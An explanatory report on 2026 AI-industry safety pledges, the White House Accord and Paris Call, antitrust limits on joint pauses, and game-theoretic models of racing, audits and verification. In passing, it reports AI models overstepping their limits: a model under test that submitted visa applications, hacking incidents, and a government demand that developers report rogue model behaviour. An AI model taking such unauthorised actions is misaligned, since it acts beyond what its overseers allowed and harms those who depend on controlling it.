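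On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The next day Altman said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Unlike a late release, a training run that never started isn't visible to outsiders. They would need an evaluator inside the company to know whether OpenAI had cancelled a run for safety or chosen a more promising one.

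*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. That support is easier to check than a claim about pacing, but a developer risks little by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the AI industry at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

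The text has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" that track what their models can do in areas such as biology, check whether the models behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems. A dedicated team would run these controls, an external auditor would check that they worked, and an independent board committee would review the auditor's reports and oversee fixes.

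The Accord does not limit the speed of development. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it originally had no timeline or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and the same day promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

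Deutscher points out that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices. Signing changes those practices only if the auditors and board committees find faults that the companies would otherwise have left uncorrected.

The Accord's origins help explain why it leaves out speed. Its chief architect was Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who was not among the four leaders of 12 September. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for the draft. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so a slowdown could reduce its sales, and a limit on speed would probably have lost the support of both Huang and Trump. Zuckerberg called the result "a start"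 and something the whole industry could agree on.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that is broader than the Accord. It includes a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a shared public store of non-sensitive test results, and warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

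Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence calls for such evaluation to be consistent with existing practices, which gives a developer that thinks its current arrangements are enough an excuse to change nothing.

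In the declaration, developers committed to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. A company with such a mechanism can pause more easily, but the declaration doesn't specify when it must do so. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

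The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China.

| Company | White House Accord | Paris Call |
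|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign |
| SpaceX | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign |

No Chinese developer signed either document. Two of the four companies whose leaders called for a slower pace in September did not join the Paris Call, even though it doesn't require anyone to slow down. They may have objected to particular wording or preferred to deal with Washington, so their absence is weak evidence about how much they care about safety.

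### Why the leaders agreed

The agreement on 12 September came so quickly that it looks like tipping, in which each adopter makes adoption more attractive to the next. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but joined this one within an hour. Amodei had already committed publicly, so the others were less likely to look weak or alarmist if they agreed.

But much of the agreement predated that Saturday. In January, Amodei and Hassabis had both spoken in favour of a coordinated pause, and two of OpenAI's most senior researchers had signed the July letter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body to test models before release. The essay may have led people to announce views they already held. The tipping models also describe companies adopting a safety measure, while most of what spread in those nine hours was statements of support.

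Endorsing an expensive policy can have a low expected cost if the endorsement barely changes the policy's chance of passing. Suppose a speed limit would cost a developer 1,000, and its endorsement raises the chance of such a limit by half a percentage point. The endorsement then costs it 5 on average. If it brings goodwill worth 10, the developer gains by endorsing a rule that it hopes will never pass. Trump's opposition to new restrictions kept the chance of a limit low, so the September statements are weaker evidence that developers wanted one than the same words would have been if Congress had been about to vote.

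The statements also shifted part of the responsibility for slowing down to the government, since somebody has to enforce a limit on every company's speed. Amodei had a good reason to ask for this, because a company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. The White House responded by praising the companies' "self-policing", so after the Accord neither the companies nor the government had taken the difficult step of limiting speed.

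### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected a different motive. Late on 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls for a slowdown would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that keep out new competitors. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

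Rules that apply equally to everyone can still protect large companies from smaller competitors. If outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $100 million would spend 20%. The FRONTIER Act would cover only leading developers, so a small company wouldn't have to pay until it neared the frontier, but the cost could still discourage it from trying to get there.

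A limit on speed is harder to explain by self-interest, because its effect on competition depends on its form. A cap on model capability would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Requiring every company to slow by the same proportion would make the current order last longer, which would suit the leaders. Companies behind the frontier would gain most from a limit that applied only to those ahead of them, so self-interest could explain their support too.

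Sacks's dare is not a fair test of sincerity. A developer with the payoffs of the coordination game sincerely wants everyone to slow down but may still refuse to go first. Its refusal would look the same as that of a company that only wanted protective rules. If a company slowed down alone, to its real disadvantage, that would be strong evidence against Sacks's suspicion.

The companies had partial answers. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict their output. OpenAI then held back a model within about two weeks of the dare. None of this amounts to a sustained slowdown. Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei proposed legislation in November, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

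Other critics thought the companies had too little regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology supported outside testing but told Rubio-Licht that testers can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody can make the company fix the problems they find.

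### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, and different leaders may have had different motives. But each explanation leads to different expectations about what the companies will do.

| Development | If a tipping point was reached | If the statements were cheap | If leaders want protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure falls | Companies keep the new measures | Companies let them lapse | Companies keep lobbying |
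| A rule that would cost leaders more than small rivals is likely to pass | Leaders support it | Leaders withdraw their support | Leaders try to rewrite it |
| Evaluators can see how fast research is going | Several companies have slowed | No company has slowed | No company has slowed without a law |

The midterms on 3 November were an early test, because a promise made for the election should have faded afterwards. Later that month, Anthropic delayed a frontier model by six weeks, which is weak evidence against an election-season trick. However, the delay was for work on new protections for that one model, and a company might do that without any wider plan to slow down.

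Published release dates are also poor evidence about pace. A company can postpone a release while its researchers use the finished model to build the next one. Better measures would be how much computing power the company uses for research into stronger models and what share of that research AI does. Evaluators with the access Amodei described could check both, provided the company let them publish their findings.

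Lobbying records would help test the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks's explanation becomes more likely if a company supports evaluators in public but asks legislators for exemptions that only large developers can use. Support for a rule that exempts small developers and restricts only the most advanced models would make it less likely.

The explanation that these statements required little of the companies fits the Accord best. Its signatories promised controls they mostly had already, and the president had ruled out limits on growth. The explanation fits the promise on evaluators less well, because keeping that promise will show outsiders internal problems that could embarrass the companies, delay a release or support a lawsuit.

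### Compliance by early December

Federal pressure grew somewhat after the signing. On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. It warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

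On 3 December, nine weeks after signing the Accord, the six companies agreed with the task force on their first deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
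| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum requirements for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check its compliance |

Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Shared deadlines make it easier to see who is late, and the slowest carmakers fitted automatic brakes only as their own deadline approached. But the carmakers had a pass-or-fail test for braking systems, whereas each signatory of the Accord will set its own minimum standards.

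The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet all five deadlines before an auditor had examined any models.

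## Pledges, audits and common rules that could end the waiting

A developer that fears being the only one to keep a promise can make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if named rivals, or enough of them, make it too.

### Pledges that bind only when enough developers sign

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, each developer gets 6 if both adopt a safety measure and 5 if neither does. A developer that adopts alone gets 3. Suppose both can sign a pledge to adopt that binds only if both sign. If its rival refuses, a developer that signs still gets 5, because the pledge never takes effect. If its rival signs, it gets 6 by signing and 5 by refusing. Signing therefore can't make a developer worse off, however little it trusts its rival to sign, as long as neither can break the pledge afterwards.

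With more developers, somebody has to decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose there are five developers, and adopting the measure costs a developer 4 but adds 1.5 to each developer's payoff, including its own. A developer that adopts alone loses 2.5, but if all five adopt, each gains 3.5. The last column of the table assumes that each developer has an independent 90% chance of being able to sign, since its board or government might forbid signing.

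| Signatures needed | Gain for each signatory | Gain for each holdout | Total gain | Chance that enough can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | None hold out | 17.5 | 59% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 99% |

If three signatures are enough, a fourth developer would gain 2 by joining and 4.5 by staying out. Two developers therefore hold out, and since all five would like to be among those two, the waiting starts again. If all five must sign, nobody can gain by staying out, but a single developer can block the pledge. Multiplying the total gain by the chance that enough developers can sign gives 10.3 for five signatures, 12.9 for four and 10.4 for three. Requiring four is therefore best in this example, even though one developer stays out.

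The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it. Those countries also had to account for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986, so many small users could not have brought the treaty into force without the large ones. A pledge among AI developers could similarly require its signatories to hold a minimum share of computing power as well as reach a minimum number.

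The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them in these chemicals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that nearly every country eventually joined. In the example, a penalty of more than 2.5 for each holdout would bring in the fourth and fifth developers even if the agreement needed only three signatures.

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) reports an experiment that separated two reasons for not contributing, the fear that too few others will and the hope that enough others will. Each member of a seven-person group could contribute $5, and everyone received $10 if enough members did. In one version, contributors got their money back if too few people gave. In another, everyone had to pay once enough had volunteered. The refund made little difference, but requiring everyone to pay raised contributions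 sharply.

A conditional pledge with a low threshold resembles the refund, because it protects signatories from adopting alone but leaves them tempted to let others adopt instead. A law that extended a measure to the whole industry once enough developers had signed would be closer to the second rule.

A country that is far ahead may have less reason to sign a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning a race may prefer a verified treaty if the race is dangerous enough. Suppose the treaty is worth 1 to the leader, winning is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96, so the leader signs. If winning is worth 2.5 instead, racing is worth 1.2, and the other country has to offer concessions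 worth at least 0.2 to get the leader to sign.

### What happens to those who break a pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In the main example, a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but may have an accident and lose everything it has earned. Once the risk of an accident exceeds about 33%, two careful developers do better than two careless ones. But without pledges or punishment, carelessness still spreads when the risk is below about 78%.

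Before each race, the two developers can agree to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and nobody punishes a developer for refusing. The most successful strategy at intermediate risks is to accept, keep the agreement, punish a partner that breaks it, and be careless if the partner refuses. Suppose the risk is 50% and the prize is worth 100 per round of careful development. If we ignore the small income during the race, two careful developers get 50 per round each and two careless ones get 37.5. A careless developer would get 75 against a careful one, but it can't get this by refusing, because its rival would then be careless too.

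A developer could still accept the pledge and then cheat. In the model by Han and colleagues, punishment reduces the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing the cheater also slows the honest developer from 1 to 0.7, the honest developer still finishes first. If it slows the honest developer from 1 to 0, the cheater wins, and Han and colleagues find that cheaters can survive in this case. An outside institution can punish cheaters without slowing the honest developer, and in the model this produces similar results to effective punishment by rivals.

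At low risks, most developers in the model refuse to commit and are careless. Han and colleagues count this as a good outcome, and show that punishing every careless developer, including those that promised nothing, would suppress useful innovation. But an accident in their model hurts only the careless developer. If a 20% risk threatened everyone, leaving developers free to refuse would be hard to defend.

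Developers' existing promises to stop would be difficult to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had committed to halt development when their safeguards were inadequate. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's commitment was clearer but covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta might not be bound by it if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

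### Sharing the prize and paying for harm

Developers could also make winning the race less valuable by agreeing to a windfall clause, under which each promises to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. To encourage firms to join, they suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

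Suppose the leading firm's capability is 0.2 above its closest rival's, everyone knows this, and each firm considers defeat as bad as disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If a safe win is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and its rival's is 0. Now suppose a clause requires the winner to donate half of the prize, and each firm values donated money half as much as money it keeps. Losing is no longer as bad as disaster, so the rival puts less pressure on the leader, and the leader raises its safety level to 0.3. The clause therefore increases the leader's expected payoff to 0.225 and its rival's to 0.075.

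The greatest difficulty is making sure the winner pays. Bova and colleagues point out that a company with such large profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

Legal liability makes careless development more expensive, and in the model of Choi and colleagues it discourages early release. But because a company can't lose more than it owns, liability deters accidents the company could survive better than it deters catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the risk in advance, though insurers could hardly cover a catastrophic loss.

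### When a joint pause breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn it without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

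*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to four ways of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Design | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Its own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, as a likely restriction of output |
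| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor, which applies when any developer's model fails a test | Considerable, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

A conditional pledge to pause is a pausing agreement, so the design that makes it safest to go first has the highest legal risk. The shared auditor is risky because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Stopping only the company whose model failed would probably be even safer legally, but it would not protect that company from rivals that carried on.

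The calls for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 led to a lawsuit within a week. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

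Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Such statements help each developer learn what its rivals are willing to do, but a plaintiff can present them as evidence of an agreement. A court may find that they show only similar opinions. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors' parallel behaviour as illegal without an agreement.

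Most cooperation on safety carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause. Felstead expects courts would probably allow developers to test one another's models or share incident reports. Developers should avoid exchanging prices or planned release dates, which could reduce competition between them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research and standard setting under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government under this law also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of triple that amount. But the law's protection for joint ventures does not cover restrictions on output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

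Official guidance would be quicker than a new law but offer less protection, because private plaintiffs could still sue. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers to keep out competitors.

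### One speed limit for every developer

A common rule is a requirement that binds all competing developers at once. If a government imposes it, developers don't need an antitrust exemption and no developer has to go first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much a common speed limit might achieve.

The model covers a critical period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A further 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before AI reaches its most dangerous stages.

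| Case | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even 0.06% of it after 69 months is about three times as much as half of it was at the start.

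These figures describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the racing labs' research share is 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are only 5% to 10%, and the model can't reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12%.

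The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress. If it made none, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The common rule in the model maximises the labs' combined payoff. That payoff excludes what the public would lose if useful AI arrived later and most of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

The next table shows what happens if one lab limits its research and the other two respond in their own interest.

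| Research share of the careful lab | Response of each rival | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three use this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, one lab's restraint reduces risk less than a third as much as a common rule does. Its rivals slow down a little, from 50%, but continue to compete with each other. But if the commercial prize is less than three times the value each surviving lab keeps anyway, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

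Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about going first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, because the rival will also pause if it gets too far ahead of safety knowledge. Labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't respond to each other month by month, so Gan's table probably understates what one lab could achieve by slowing down on condition that its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's commitment can slow its rivals. But even in these more favourable models, rivals have to see the restraint and believe it will last.

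### Why audits alone do not slow the race

An auditor can make a developer devote more of its computing power to safety without making the developer slow down. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, even though labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which uses all their remaining computing power. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%.

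In this model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But each lab increases its capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%. Labs speed up because safety work makes speed less dangerous without reducing the reward for being first. The White House Accord, which covers controls and audits, would therefore not slow the race in the model.

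Audits can still be useful. In the model, the higher safety share lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, slightly more than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. Audits can also support a speed limit by checking that developers keep to it. The model assumes that labs spend the extra computing power on safety, so it doesn't show how well real auditors would enforce this.

Labs would also slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None could then get ahead, and research at one lab would increase the danger from every lab. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave out much of their research. Publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the three-lab model does not include.

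### A common rule and a foreign rival

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge. There is less left to absorb as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

A common rule in the leading country now achieves far less. At the research share of 0.06%, the follower overtakes the leader after about 14 months. If the leader keeps safety spending at 5% and chooses the safest constant pace that preserves its lead, the risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 57%, compared with 80% if both countries race. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

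If both countries pause for two years and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 7%, assuming the danger ends when the first country completes the critical period. If the follower's system remains dangerous until the follower also completes that period, the risk is still 79%. A pause may therefore need an agreement on what each country does afterwards.

### Why restraint gets harder to verify

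A joint pause stops research but not the supply of new chips. A country that secretly resumes work after two years has much more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it needs less time to overtake its rival. The rival then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, even though the gap between their systems hasn't changed.

Gan shows how this can end an agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating stops being profitable if the chance of being caught in time is at least

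(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32%

Monitoring discovers a secret programme at a constant hazard rate *m* per month. If the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in that time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the response time doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056.

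| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until about month 32, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research, the agreement can last until about month 25, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement can last only until month 11.

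These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the deadline itself has a more general cause, the growth of computing power. In the model, limiting new computing power would therefore also delay the deadline or keep it from arriving.

The minimum level of monitoring needed to deter a government that compares expected gains would still let a secret programme succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence also requires the other country to be willing to resume the race if it discovers a secret programme. If racing is dangerous enough, that country would rather keep waiting, and even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter the cheater. Under the risks in the 75% scenario, the threat to resume becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until about month 10.

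Agreements between closely matched rivals are harder still. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading AI companies are often only weeks apart, so an annual audit would come much too late, and a pause among them would probably need evaluators on site every day.

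### Whom the laws and proposals would bind

Three American states have passed laws that set common rules for the large frontier developers they cover, which removes part of the disadvantage of being careful alone. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

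| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | When | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
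| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier AI companies | If Congress passes it | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on speed |
| Hassabis's standards body | Its members, unless a law makes it compulsory | If companies or governments set it up | Common standards |

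The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws limits the speed of development. They make it harder to save money by skipping a framework or an audit, but a developer gains as much as before by releasing a better model first. The audits also begin late for an industry that releases new models every few months.

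The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed could set common tests before the law requires them. The antitrust protection for setting standards might cover some of its work, but probably not a decision by its members to stop development together. If no law backed it, members could also leave whenever its tests became inconvenient. The nuclear industry's inspection body had no legal authority either, but a regulator could close a plant that ignored its findings.

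In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation that would go further than the state laws. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. The plan would let the government block risky training, and it would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

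A fixed wait restrains developers more as AI research accelerates. If a new generation takes 180 days to build, a 60-day wait that stops all work on it makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle. Companies could reduce the delay by doing some of the work with older models during the wait.

Gan's paper on agreements examines a similar rule, which limits researchers to models from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk from 75% to 68% if there is no foreign rival, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87% if a rival is racing. Most of the delay comes near the end of the critical period, which lets the rival catch up just when the systems are most dangerous. A rule that spread the delay over the whole period would avoid much of this problem.

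Amodei combines the proposal with controls on chip exports and coordination with China. Better protection of research secrets would also help give the leader room to slow down. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto a bill and has promised not to stifle AI's growth.

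According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. A company can probably wait two weeks without losing its lead, even if its rivals don't. If it waited 60 to 90 days while a rival only a few weeks behind did not, it could lose that lead, so the longer wait is the part of the plan that most needs to bind everyone.
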